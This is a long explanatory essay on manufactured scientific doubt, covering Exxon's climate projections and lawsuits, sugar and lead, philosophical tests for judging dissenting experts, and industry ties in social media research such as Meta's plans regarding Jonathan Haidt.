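The foundation's handling of an animal study is harder to defend. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* reports that in 1970 the foundation withheld findings linking sugar to raised blood fats through gut bacteria, and possibly to bladder cancer. The foundation also stopped funding the work. The results were preliminary, so nobody knows whether the finished study would have confirmed them.

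Nutrition researchers now think saturated fat matters less for heart disease, and sugar more, than they once thought. They still have no consensus on sugar comparable to the one on smoking.

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists began warning the company's managers about global warming in 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and taken the other four from outside research.

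They scored each projection in two ways. The first compared the predicted warming per decade with the observed warming. A good climate model can fail this test if the forecaster misjudges how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The second therefore compared warming with the change in the heating effect of human emissions. A projection passed if its difference from the observed figure was within the margin of error.

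Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. These pass rates give the paper's range of 63% to 83%.

They also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a model predicts 0.25°C, the model is off by 0.05°C and the assumption of no warming is off by 0.20°C, so the model scores 75%. On the first measure, Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. Eighteen academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69%.

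Company executives described the science very differently. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference in temperature at 1.3°C. Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2004, the company still said uncertainties limited its ability to determine people's role in recent climate change.

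Some of this research demonstrably reached senior people, unlike a junior chemist's report at Reynolds. An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee in 1977, and managers received the 1982 projection in a widely circulated briefing. A 1988 internal memo proposed that Exxon emphasise the uncertainty in the science.

ExxonMobil has said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. Its main answer is that it hid nothing, because its scientists published their research openly and took part in the IPCC's work. This is a strong reply to the accusation of secrecy, since half of the 16 projections came from published work and the internal ones largely agreed with what academics were publishing at the time. It is a weaker reply to the accusation of deception. A technical paper on how the ocean absorbs heat did not make Raymond's statement on television accurate, and most people who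 heard him had not read the paper.

Supran and Oreskes disclose in the paper that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell oil shares. Their scoring is fairly easy to check because the projections and temperature records are public.

### The climate lawsuits

ExxonMobil won an early case in 2019, when a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved the company misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. He added that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

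Most of the later suits come from cities, counties and states seeking compensation for the costs of a warmer climate. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The state's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in May 2025 that federal law did not block the claims, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The companies, which deny wrongdoing, appealed to the US Supreme Court with the Trump administration's support. The companies count nearly 60 similar suits, according to Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026).

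The court heard the case on October 5, 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes Boulder's lawyer arguing that the case was about deception, while several justices treated it as a dispute over pollution that crosses state lines. Justices also asked whether they could rule before the Colorado courts had finished. One justice has withdrawn, so a 4–4 split is possible. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expects a decision in 2027. The ruling will probably determine whether many of these suits can continue, but it will not settle whether the companies lied.

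Meanwhile, other cases are moving ahead:

- In Massachusetts, the attorney general has filed previously undisclosed documents about Exxon's internal deliberations, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*.
- In Oregon, a judge ruled on November 2, 2026 that a suit for more than $51 billion could proceed, and rejected all but one of over 20 motions to dismiss it, as the plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026), announced.
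- In Washington State, a judge has set a trial for February 2028 in suits by two Native American tribes. The companies had asked for October 2029, Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits* reports.

### How the cases compare with tobacco

| Product | Who held the data? | Was there already a consensus? | What ended the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Mostly independent researchers, though the companies withheld some results | Yes, by the late 1950s | Lawsuits, released documents and the 1998 settlement |
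| Leaded petrol | Mostly Kehoe's laboratory until the 1960s | Yes, but the industry had paid for most of the research, and it was wrong | Independent measurements, studies of children and the catalytic converter |
| Sugar and teeth | Mostly independent researchers | Yes, and the industry accepted it | The industry did not dispute the cause |
| Sugar and the heart | Mostly independent researchers, though the foundation withheld an animal study | No | Researchers still disagree |
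| Oil | Mostly in published research, including Exxon's | Yes, by the early 1990s | Exxon dropped its open doubts in the 2010s, but the lawsuits continue |

Exxon had far less to hide than the cigarette companies, because independent scientists were reaching the same results and publishing them. Its internal papers are mainly useful as evidence of what managers had heard before they spoke publicly. They add little to the case that people are warming the planet, so a court ruling for or against Exxon would not change the science. A ruling might not end the public argument either, since the US government published a report in 2025 that played down the dangers of warming.

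Of these cases, leaded petrol is the one in which expert opinion would have misled an outsider most. A journalist who consulted the leading authority on lead in 1960 would have spoken to Kehoe, and the Public Health Service would have supported Kehoe's view. Released documents could not have corrected the mistake, because Kehoe had published his reasoning and probably believed it. Someone had to measure lead again without relying on his laboratory. Patterson could do that because he had developed his methods to date the Earth, a project the lead companies did not control.

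## How can an outsider tell honest dissent from manufactured doubt?

Alfred Wegener and Clarence Cook Little both disagreed with most specialists of their day. Wegener was right that continents move, and Little was wrong to doubt that cigarettes cause lung cancer. But someone who could not interpret gravity measurements or death rates could not tell from the evidence who was right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways people can choose between experts who disagree. They can assess the question themselves or assess how reliable the experts are. The first is rarely realistic, so philosophers have mostly proposed tests of experts' reliability.

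### Do the experts agree independently?

Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that counting the experts on each side works for an outsider only if those experts would not all make the same mistake.

If an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses a claim, a listener should multiply the odds that it is true by four (80% divided by 20%). If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view separately, the listener should multiply the odds by four again, for a combined factor of 16. A student who repeats whatever the first expert says adds nothing, because the student would have agreed even if the expert were wrong. A colleague who agrees with the first expert 90% of the time also adds nothing if agreement is just as likely when the expert is wrong. But if the colleague checks the work, and agrees 90% of the time when the expert is right and 45% when the expert is wrong, that agreement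 doubles the odds, for a combined factor of eight.

The philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but in *When experts disagree* he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. For example, a follower who chose a leader carefully gives some evidence that the leader is reliable.

Outsiders can rarely estimate these percentages, but they can often find out whether the evidence came from separate sources. Separate groups in several countries built the case against cigarettes using different kinds of study. The case for leaded petrol came mostly from Robert Kehoe's laboratory, so the agreement of doctors who trusted its work added little to Kehoe's opinion.

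### Is the field open to criticism?

The philosopher Helen Longino argued that scientists become objective mainly by criticising one another, since people seldom notice their own assumptions. In her view, a healthy field has places to publish criticism, and its researchers respond to that criticism, share public standards, and listen to qualified people whatever their status. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes adds that a diverse community is more likely to notice a shared prejudice.

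Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* gives an example from biology. Researchers influenced by stereotypes about women described the human egg as passively waiting for sperm and neglected the egg's chemical activity. They probably weren't consciously sexist, and the description seemed to fit what they saw.

Outsiders can check whether journals print serious critics, but it is harder for them to spot an assumption that the whole field shares. Furman points out that spotting one can take as much training as the research itself. For instance, people who use a measure of inflation seldom know that statisticians had to decide how much weight to give different households.

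### Who is speaking, and what have they got right before?

Goldman thinks experts' past performance may be the best guide to whom to trust. Ordinary people cannot calculate when the next solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, it is reasonable to trust astronomers about things that nobody else can check. This test is less useful for a claim such as "cigarettes have not been proved to cause cancer", which no single event will confirm or refute.

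An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If an outsider knows only that one of two experts has a reason to mislead, it makes sense to prefer the other. Goldman finds bias across an entire discipline harder to deal with, because then the other experts cannot correct it.

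Elizabeth Anderson combines several of these tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), asking first whether the speakers are qualified, honest and willing to answer critics, and then whether the trustworthy ones agree. Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do this for global warming. That is plausible for a subject with regular, detailed assessment reports. The same method would have given the wrong answer about lead in 1960, because Kehoe would have passed the tests.

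### Do the dissenters offer a testable alternative?

Dissenters can find a real mistake without having a theory of their own. But a dissenter who only asks for more proof can keep asking forever, without the risk of being wrong that comes with proposing a rival explanation. Wegener claimed that the continents were moving, which later researchers could measure. Little never described any evidence researchers could have collected that would have changed his mind.

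Goldman suggests that an expert who keeps answering objections probably knows more than one who never does, even if the listener cannot follow the details. This sign is unreliable in court or on television, because a well-coached speaker can answer smoothly without knowing much.

### Can anyone define harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, looked for a rule for identifying dissent that holds back knowledge. They began with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to pay scientists $10,000 for work contradicting the IPCC's fourth assessment report. The offer looks improper, but they found it hard to say exactly why. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and wanting money or fame can usefully push them to try different approaches. It is also hard to prove anyone's motives.

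Their rule instead concerns the research and who would suffer if it were wrong. Dissent is harmful, they argue, if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards in its field.
3. It protects producers from false alarms by exposing the public to more risk.
4. The producers and the people at risk are largely different.

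They illustrate the second and third conditions with bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. That made them less likely to raise a false alarm but more likely to miss a real danger, and it broke one of toxicologists' written standards.

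Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick" graph, in which Michael Mann and colleagues showed temperatures rising sharply in the 20th century after centuries of little change. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked its data and statistics in 2003 and 2005. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, then demanded Mann's data, computer code and funding history. Mann needed legal advice and lost research time. Biddle and Leuschner argue that such pressure can also make scientists afraid to study certain subjects or state their conclusions firmly.

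They call the criticism of the graph deeply flawed. But a National Research Council panel concluded in 2006 that McIntyre and McKitrick had found a real weakness in the statistical method, although it made little difference to the overall result. The harm came mostly from how politicians used the criticism. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* similarly objects that skewed research combined with effective publicity does the damage. Severe consequences and hidden agendas make this more likely, but dissent can be harmful without them.

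The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any rule for telling the two apart will work. Their 2014 paper, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, rejects two popular conditions for taking dissenters seriously: that they respond to criticism, and that they share some of the field's standards. Wegener's case shows why the second condition is risky, since American geologists rejected his work partly because it broke their rules for doing geology.

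A test based on money has similar problems. Anyone who ignored every scientist with a financial interest would have to ignore Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair who had investments in alternative energy. Furman repeats both examples from other authors.

Michael Siegel's experience suggests that suspicion can also discourage useful criticism. Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he objected that campaigners were exaggerating how quickly secondhand smoke harms the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that some then accused him of taking tobacco money, and that a tobacco policy email list expelled him. This is his own account, but he quotes the expulsion message.

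In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that trying to suppress bad dissent may make matters worse, and that scientists should work on earning trust. Furman retells their example of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who rejected mainstream AIDS science because he suspected scientists of racism. The resulting policies led to about 330,000 avoidable deaths. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that a few dissenting scientists would have mattered much less if Mbeki had trusted the others.

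Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* replies that leaving dissent alone can be dangerous too, and that scientists cannot rely on education to solve the problem. Nash is right about the danger, but there are milder options than suppression. For example, publishing who paid for a study and what they left out gives readers more information without preventing anyone from speaking.

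### Four dissenters

The table applies the tests to two dissenters who were wrong about smoking and two who were right about their main claim. It uses what an outsider could have learned at the time.

| Test | Ronald Fisher, 1958 | C. C. Little, 1959 | Alfred Wegener, 1920s | Barry Marshall, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did independent evidence support the view they opposed? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
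| Was the field open to critics? | Yes | Yes | Less so in the United States | Yes, after some rejections |
| Did they have a strong record in the field? | Yes, in statistics | Yes, in cancer genetics | No, he was a meteorologist | No, he was a young doctor |
| Did they have a financial interest? | Yes, as a paid consultant | Yes, as an industry employee | None known | None obvious |
| Did they offer a testable rival? | Yes, shared genes | No | Yes, though his mechanism failed | Yes, and he ran trials |

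The test of track record gives the wrong answer in all four cases, because Fisher and Little were far more eminent in relevant subjects than Wegener or Marshall. The interests test does best here, but it would have missed Joseph Berkson, who doubted the smoking studies before the industry paid him. Four well-known cases chosen with hindsight cannot show how often any test works.

Fisher passes the last test because he proposed something researchers could check, but he was still wrong. These tests are better for identifying dissent that scientists should answer than dissent that is correct. Fisher may have been sincere, but the companies that publicised his letters wanted only to keep the question open.

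Peter Duesberg is a more difficult case. Furman names him as a scientist who lent legitimacy to the denial that HIV causes AIDS. He was a distinguished virologist, had no obvious industry backing, and proposed a testable alternative, that drug use caused AIDS. Researchers tested it, and in 1995 a British team reported that death rates had risen steeply among haemophiliacs infected with HIV by contaminated blood products, but not among uninfected ones. An outsider who judged Duesberg only by his credentials, funding and theory would have been misled, and the independent evidence against him was a better guide.

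In 1984, no one yet knew whether Marshall was right. An outsider could reasonably have thought he might be, and waited for the antibiotic trials.

### The airborne spread of COVID-19

Experts can also mislead the public by defending a consensus too firmly. On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The WHO believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and that these were too heavy to stay in the air. It advised people to keep at least a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces.

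This view had some basis, although a disease can travel through the air without being as infectious as measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others, while a person with the early coronavirus infected only two or three.

The WHO also relied on a long-standing rule about size. Infection specialists called particles larger than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) droplets and assumed that they fell to the ground within a metre or two, while smaller particles, called aerosols, could float. Basic physics does not support this boundary, because many particles larger than five microns can stay in the air long enough to drift across a room. In still air, a 100-micron drop falls 1.5 metres in about six seconds, a 20-micron drop in about two minutes and a 5-micron drop in about half an hour.

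William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, had put the boundary between particles that fall and particles that float near 100 microns in the 1930s. Later experiments showed that tuberculosis, which takes hold deep in the lungs, spreads in particles smaller than about five microns. In 2021 Katie Randall, the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr and other colleagues traced the five-micron boundary back through decades of papers. They concluded that health officials had mistaken the size that reaches the deep lung for the size that floats.

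In 1910 the American health officer Charles Chapin argued that most infections spread by close contact, and he worried that people who feared airborne infection would neglect hygiene. His view became so influential that later specialists demanded unusually strong evidence before calling a disease airborne.

Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, led a group of 36 specialists who appealed to the WHO in early April 2020. In July, she and Donald Milton published a call for precautions that 239 scientists supported. They could point to outbreaks that were hard to explain by droplets alone. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March, for instance, 61 people sang for about two and a half hours. Fifty-three of them had confirmed or probable COVID-19 afterwards, and two died.

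The WHO changed its position in stages. In July 2020 it accepted that aerosols might spread the virus in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but asked for more research. It stated the risk more clearly in 2021. In 2022 Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, said the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. In April 2024 the WHO and several disease control agencies adopted new terms for infections that travel "through the air", with no fixed boundary between droplets and aerosols.

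The test of openness would have helped here. Critics complained that the WHO relied mainly on hospital infection specialists and consulted too few people who understood how particles move. The objectors had relevant expertise, no obvious financial interest and a theory whose practical consequences researchers could check.

The WHO's clearest mistake was to treat a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. Biddle and Leuschner use the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that people should demand stronger evidence before declaring a drug safe than before passing a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm. By the same reasoning, the WHO could have recommended opening windows in March 2020 without being sure that the virus was airborne. Nobody knows how many infections this would have prevented. Governments made their own rules, and Japan was already warning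 people about closed, crowded spaces.

### The US climate report of 2025

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report on greenhouse gases by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Roy Spencer and Ross McKitrick, the critic of the hockey stick graph. Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former oilfield services executive, had chosen the five authors but said he had not controlled their conclusions.

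The authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that many climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They also thought warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They said they had focused on subjects that other assessments played down or left out.

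More than 85 researchers, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with a review of over 400 pages. They said the report selected convenient evidence and misrepresented other people's studies. In September the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

The report does poorly on independence. All five authors had relevant qualifications, but one official had picked them, and their doubts about mainstream climate science were already well known. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for an outsider, like that of the sceptics the cigarette companies chose for the TIRC's board. The track record is mixed. Christy and Spencer built one of the main satellite temperature records, which other researchers use, but errors in it made the warming look too small until scientists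 corrected them.

The tests work better if an outsider applies them to each claim separately. Researchers agree that people are warming the planet, and the five authors did not offer a rival explanation. Economists agree much less about what the damage will cost, so disagreement about the cost is not suspicious by itself.

Environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the group, and the department disbanded it in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. The EPA had cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It withdrew the finding in February 2026 but relied on a legal argument about its powers instead of the report's science. States and environmental groups have challenged that decision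 in court.

### The CDC's statement on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. In its revised statement, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility (both versions quoted in Al Arabiya English, 2025).

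The CDC's best argument was about vaccines given before age one. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A government review in 2021 found no new studies on that question. The CDC accepted that reviewers had found strong evidence against a link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but objected that none of it came from randomised trials. It also noted that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of infant vaccines.

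FactCheck.org set out the scientists' reply in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. Researchers had not tested every vaccine separately, but they had tested each proposed cause: the MMR vaccine, aluminium, a preservative containing mercury, and the number of vaccines. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. Researchers cannot ethically meet a demand for randomised trials now, because they would have to deny some children a vaccine that prevents serious disease.

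The CDC also cited a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which covered more than 1.2 million children and found no link with autism. The agency picked out a secondary result in which each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. The researchers made over 540 secondary comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of these would look significant by chance if aluminium had no effect, and around half of those would suggest harm.

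A large study can show how big a risk might be, though no study can prove that it is exactly zero. In 2019 Danish researchers reported on 657,461 children and found a hazard ratio for autism of 0.93 after the MMR vaccine, with a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.02. Unless some confounder hid the harm, the vaccine is unlikely to have raised the average risk by more than about 2%.

The interests test raises doubts on both sides. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the CDC, used to lead Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that applauded the change. PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026) reports that he gave the keynote speech at its conference in September 2026. Offit, one of the critics FactCheck.org interviewed, has investments in the vaccine industry. The independence test is more informative, because researchers with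 different data in different countries reached the same result. The CDC's new statement also fails the test of offering a testable rival. The agency listed mechanisms to investigate but did not say what finding would persuade it to restore the old wording.

The CDC could have said that the evidence is very strong for the MMR vaccine and less direct for some others. Instead, its blanket statement suggested that every vaccine was equally in doubt. Former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that the agency's career scientists had not taken part in the change. The change would have misled people who treat official statements as a guide to expert opinion.

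In December 2025, the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID 2025) published a joint letter urging the CDC to update its page to reflect the scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC revised its statement again in July 2026 but still described that old claim as not evidence-based (Funk 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). On August 10, President Trump ordered a reduction in the number of federally recommended childhood vaccines. A week later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research, conducted in private, had produced no evidence of a link. In November, *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece from Defend Public Health, a group that opposes Kennedy, said he was redirecting hundreds of millions of dollars to research on environmental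 risks for autism.

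## Are technology and AI companies repeating the tobacco strategy?

Social media companies fund or work with many of the scientists who study their products, as the cigarette companies did. They also control most of the data, which the cigarette companies did not. The comparison with tobacco fits AI companies less well, because experts disagree about the most serious risks and some of the companies publicise those risks.

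### The case against the technology companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla asked readers to imagine a conference of more than 10,000 health researchers where tobacco companies funded many of the speakers and much of the event. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that this alluded to the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Abdallas also reported that most computer science professors at four leading universities had taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

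Most of those professors build software and do not study whether it harms people. Their closest equivalents in the tobacco case would be the chemists who designed cigarettes, not the epidemiologists. The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as a tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only company funding that authors acknowledged in the paper, and found it in 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. They also cite an earlier finding, closer to the tobacco case, that 59% of papers on ethical and social effects in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

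Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, accuse technology companies of burying inconvenient research and publishing the rest. (Cailin O'Connor also helped build the model of scientists and a propagandist.) Company scientists usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. Meta has published papers reporting that Facebook helps people grieve, encourages them to vote and improves their wellbeing. Its staff also described a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which the company reported that such a measure had failed. Meta has presumably tried some that did, so its published papers probably give too favourable a picture, even if each one is correct.

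They also argue that Meta's researchers have used looser standards for benefits than for harms. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. In one study of wellbeing, Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1. In studies of the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners used a stricter rule because they were testing many outcomes. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before correcting for the number of tests and 0.076 afterwards. The corrected result missed the usual threshold but would have met the looser one. The correction was good practice, so the better criticism is of the looser threshold in the wellbeing study.

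Control of data is the more serious problem. Doll and Hill could ask patients how much they smoked, and no cigarette company could stop them. But a researcher who wants to know which posts a teenager saw, and why the software chose them, usually needs the company's help. Platforms gave researchers broad access in the mid-2010s but cut it back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained information that an academic collected on millions of Facebook users. Privacy was a good reason for caution, but it is hard to see how it explains X later telling some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

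The data that companies do share can also mislead. Meta once gave academics a dataset that left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings it had identified, and the academics discovered the error only after writing several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that this was deliberate. They are more critical of one of the 2020 election studies, because the published paper did not disclose that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. They compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution.

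Social media resembles leaded petrol more than cigarettes in how much of the evidence the industry controls. Kehoe's laboratory had most of the data on lead until Patterson found independent evidence in rocks and Greenland ice. Outside researchers can question people about social media or pay them to stop using it, but they have no record comparable to Patterson's of what a platform showed its users ten years ago.

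### Industry ties in 295 papers

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how many leading papers on social media had disclosable ties. A disclosable tie is recent funding, employment or collaboration that a journal's rules would require an author to declare. They worked in three steps:

1. They searched *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for papers on social media, and used the papers' references to pick out a core group of 295, by 1,210 authors.
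2. For each author, they looked for years in which the person had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or published with its employees. They used a public database of research papers and the companies' own announcements of grants, and checked every case of funding or employment by hand.
3. They counted a paper as tied if at least one author had a tie within the period the journal specifies, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

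| Group | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could see a tie anywhere | 20% |
| Papers for which the researchers found a tie | 49% |
| The 227 papers that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Individual authors | 21% |
| Academic editors who handled the papers | 34% |
| Reviewers who let the journal name them | 30% |

Fewer than half of the papers with ties therefore disclosed them. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues attributed such omissions to lax habits in the field rather than deliberate concealment. They guessed that many researchers do not think their ties are relevant.

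The 49% figure is the share of papers with at least one tied author, and the researchers found no ties for most authors. If each author independently has a 21% chance of a tie, a paper with three authors has a 51% chance of including at least one tied author (1 − 0.79³). The ties were also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

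The method could make industry influence look larger or smaller than it is. Collaboration was the most common tie, so many authors may never have received company money. A tie to Microsoft also counted even when the paper was about Facebook. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which editors had company funding. The researchers also could not systematically look for consulting, gifts or shares.

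The researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. This figure is less reliable because most reviewers are anonymous, and the researchers had to assume that these reviewers resembled the 82 they could identify.

The study also cannot show that the ties changed anyone's conclusions, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared only the subjects that researchers chose. Barnes and Bero had compared what tied and untied authors concluded about secondhand smoke. Ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies were funding distraction research that directs attention to users, but it could also mean that companies choose scientists who already study users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell which. In papers on mental health,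 the subject of the fiercest public argument, ties were about as common as in the sample as a whole.

The researchers have not released their data because readers could use it to identify individual scientists, so others cannot easily check the count. They declared their links to the industry, including Jevin West's role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 and Microsoft's support for a university centre to which two of them belong.

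### Meta and Jonathan Haidt

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) helped persuade several governments to restrict children's use of social media. States, school districts and families have also sued Meta, and these lawsuits have made some of its internal documents public.

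One set of documents describes a study Meta began in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs say Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on hostile media coverage. One employee said the study did show a causal effect on how people compare themselves with others. Another worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco companies' behaviour. Meta replied that the plaintiffs had taken the documents out of context, TechSpot reports.

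Meta had some reason to doubt this study. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, and people who expect to feel better may say they do. Meta could have tested that explanation with a better study, but it stopped instead. The Sugar Research Foundation made a similar decision when it ended the animal research in 1970.

The documents about Haidt became public in October 2026. Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The Spanish news report *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (Qué!, 2026) dates the discussion of this "whisper strategy" to 2023, the year before his book came out. *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (Auerbach, 2026) quotes notes in which Curtiss Cobb, a senior research executive, appears to say of academics,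 "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Another participant hoped that "Gellman", presumably the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, would write "a take-down piece".

Meta had denied the states' broader accusations when their case went to trial in August. Its lawyer told the court that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He gave this general defence two months before the notes about Haidt came out.

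The notes are strong evidence that Meta's staff wanted to discredit Haidt, but they do not show that anyone carried out the plan. Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and a prominent critic of the book, says Meta neither paid her nor approached her to influence her public statements. Heer (2026) quotes both denials in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* and reports finding no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. By contrast, historians of the tobacco industry found invoices for the letters it commissioned.

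Odgers had also published her main reviews of the research by 2020, before the discussion at Meta. Cobb apparently remarked that academics could not be co-opted, which suggests that Meta's staff did not think they could buy Haidt's critics.

Meta's wish to discredit Haidt does not show that his claim is true, because the company had a financial reason to attack a damaging claim whether it was true or false. If Meta was equally likely to attack the claim in either case, the attack does not change the odds that the claim is true. The abandoned Facebook study is more relevant because it measured something about users, though one week's results from volunteers cannot explain a long rise in teenage depression.

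The evidence on Haidt's claim is much less settled than the evidence on smoking was in 1959. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The committee also noted that some uses can hurt some teenagers. A critic of Haidt can therefore accept that particular features of Instagram are dangerous and still doubt that social media caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

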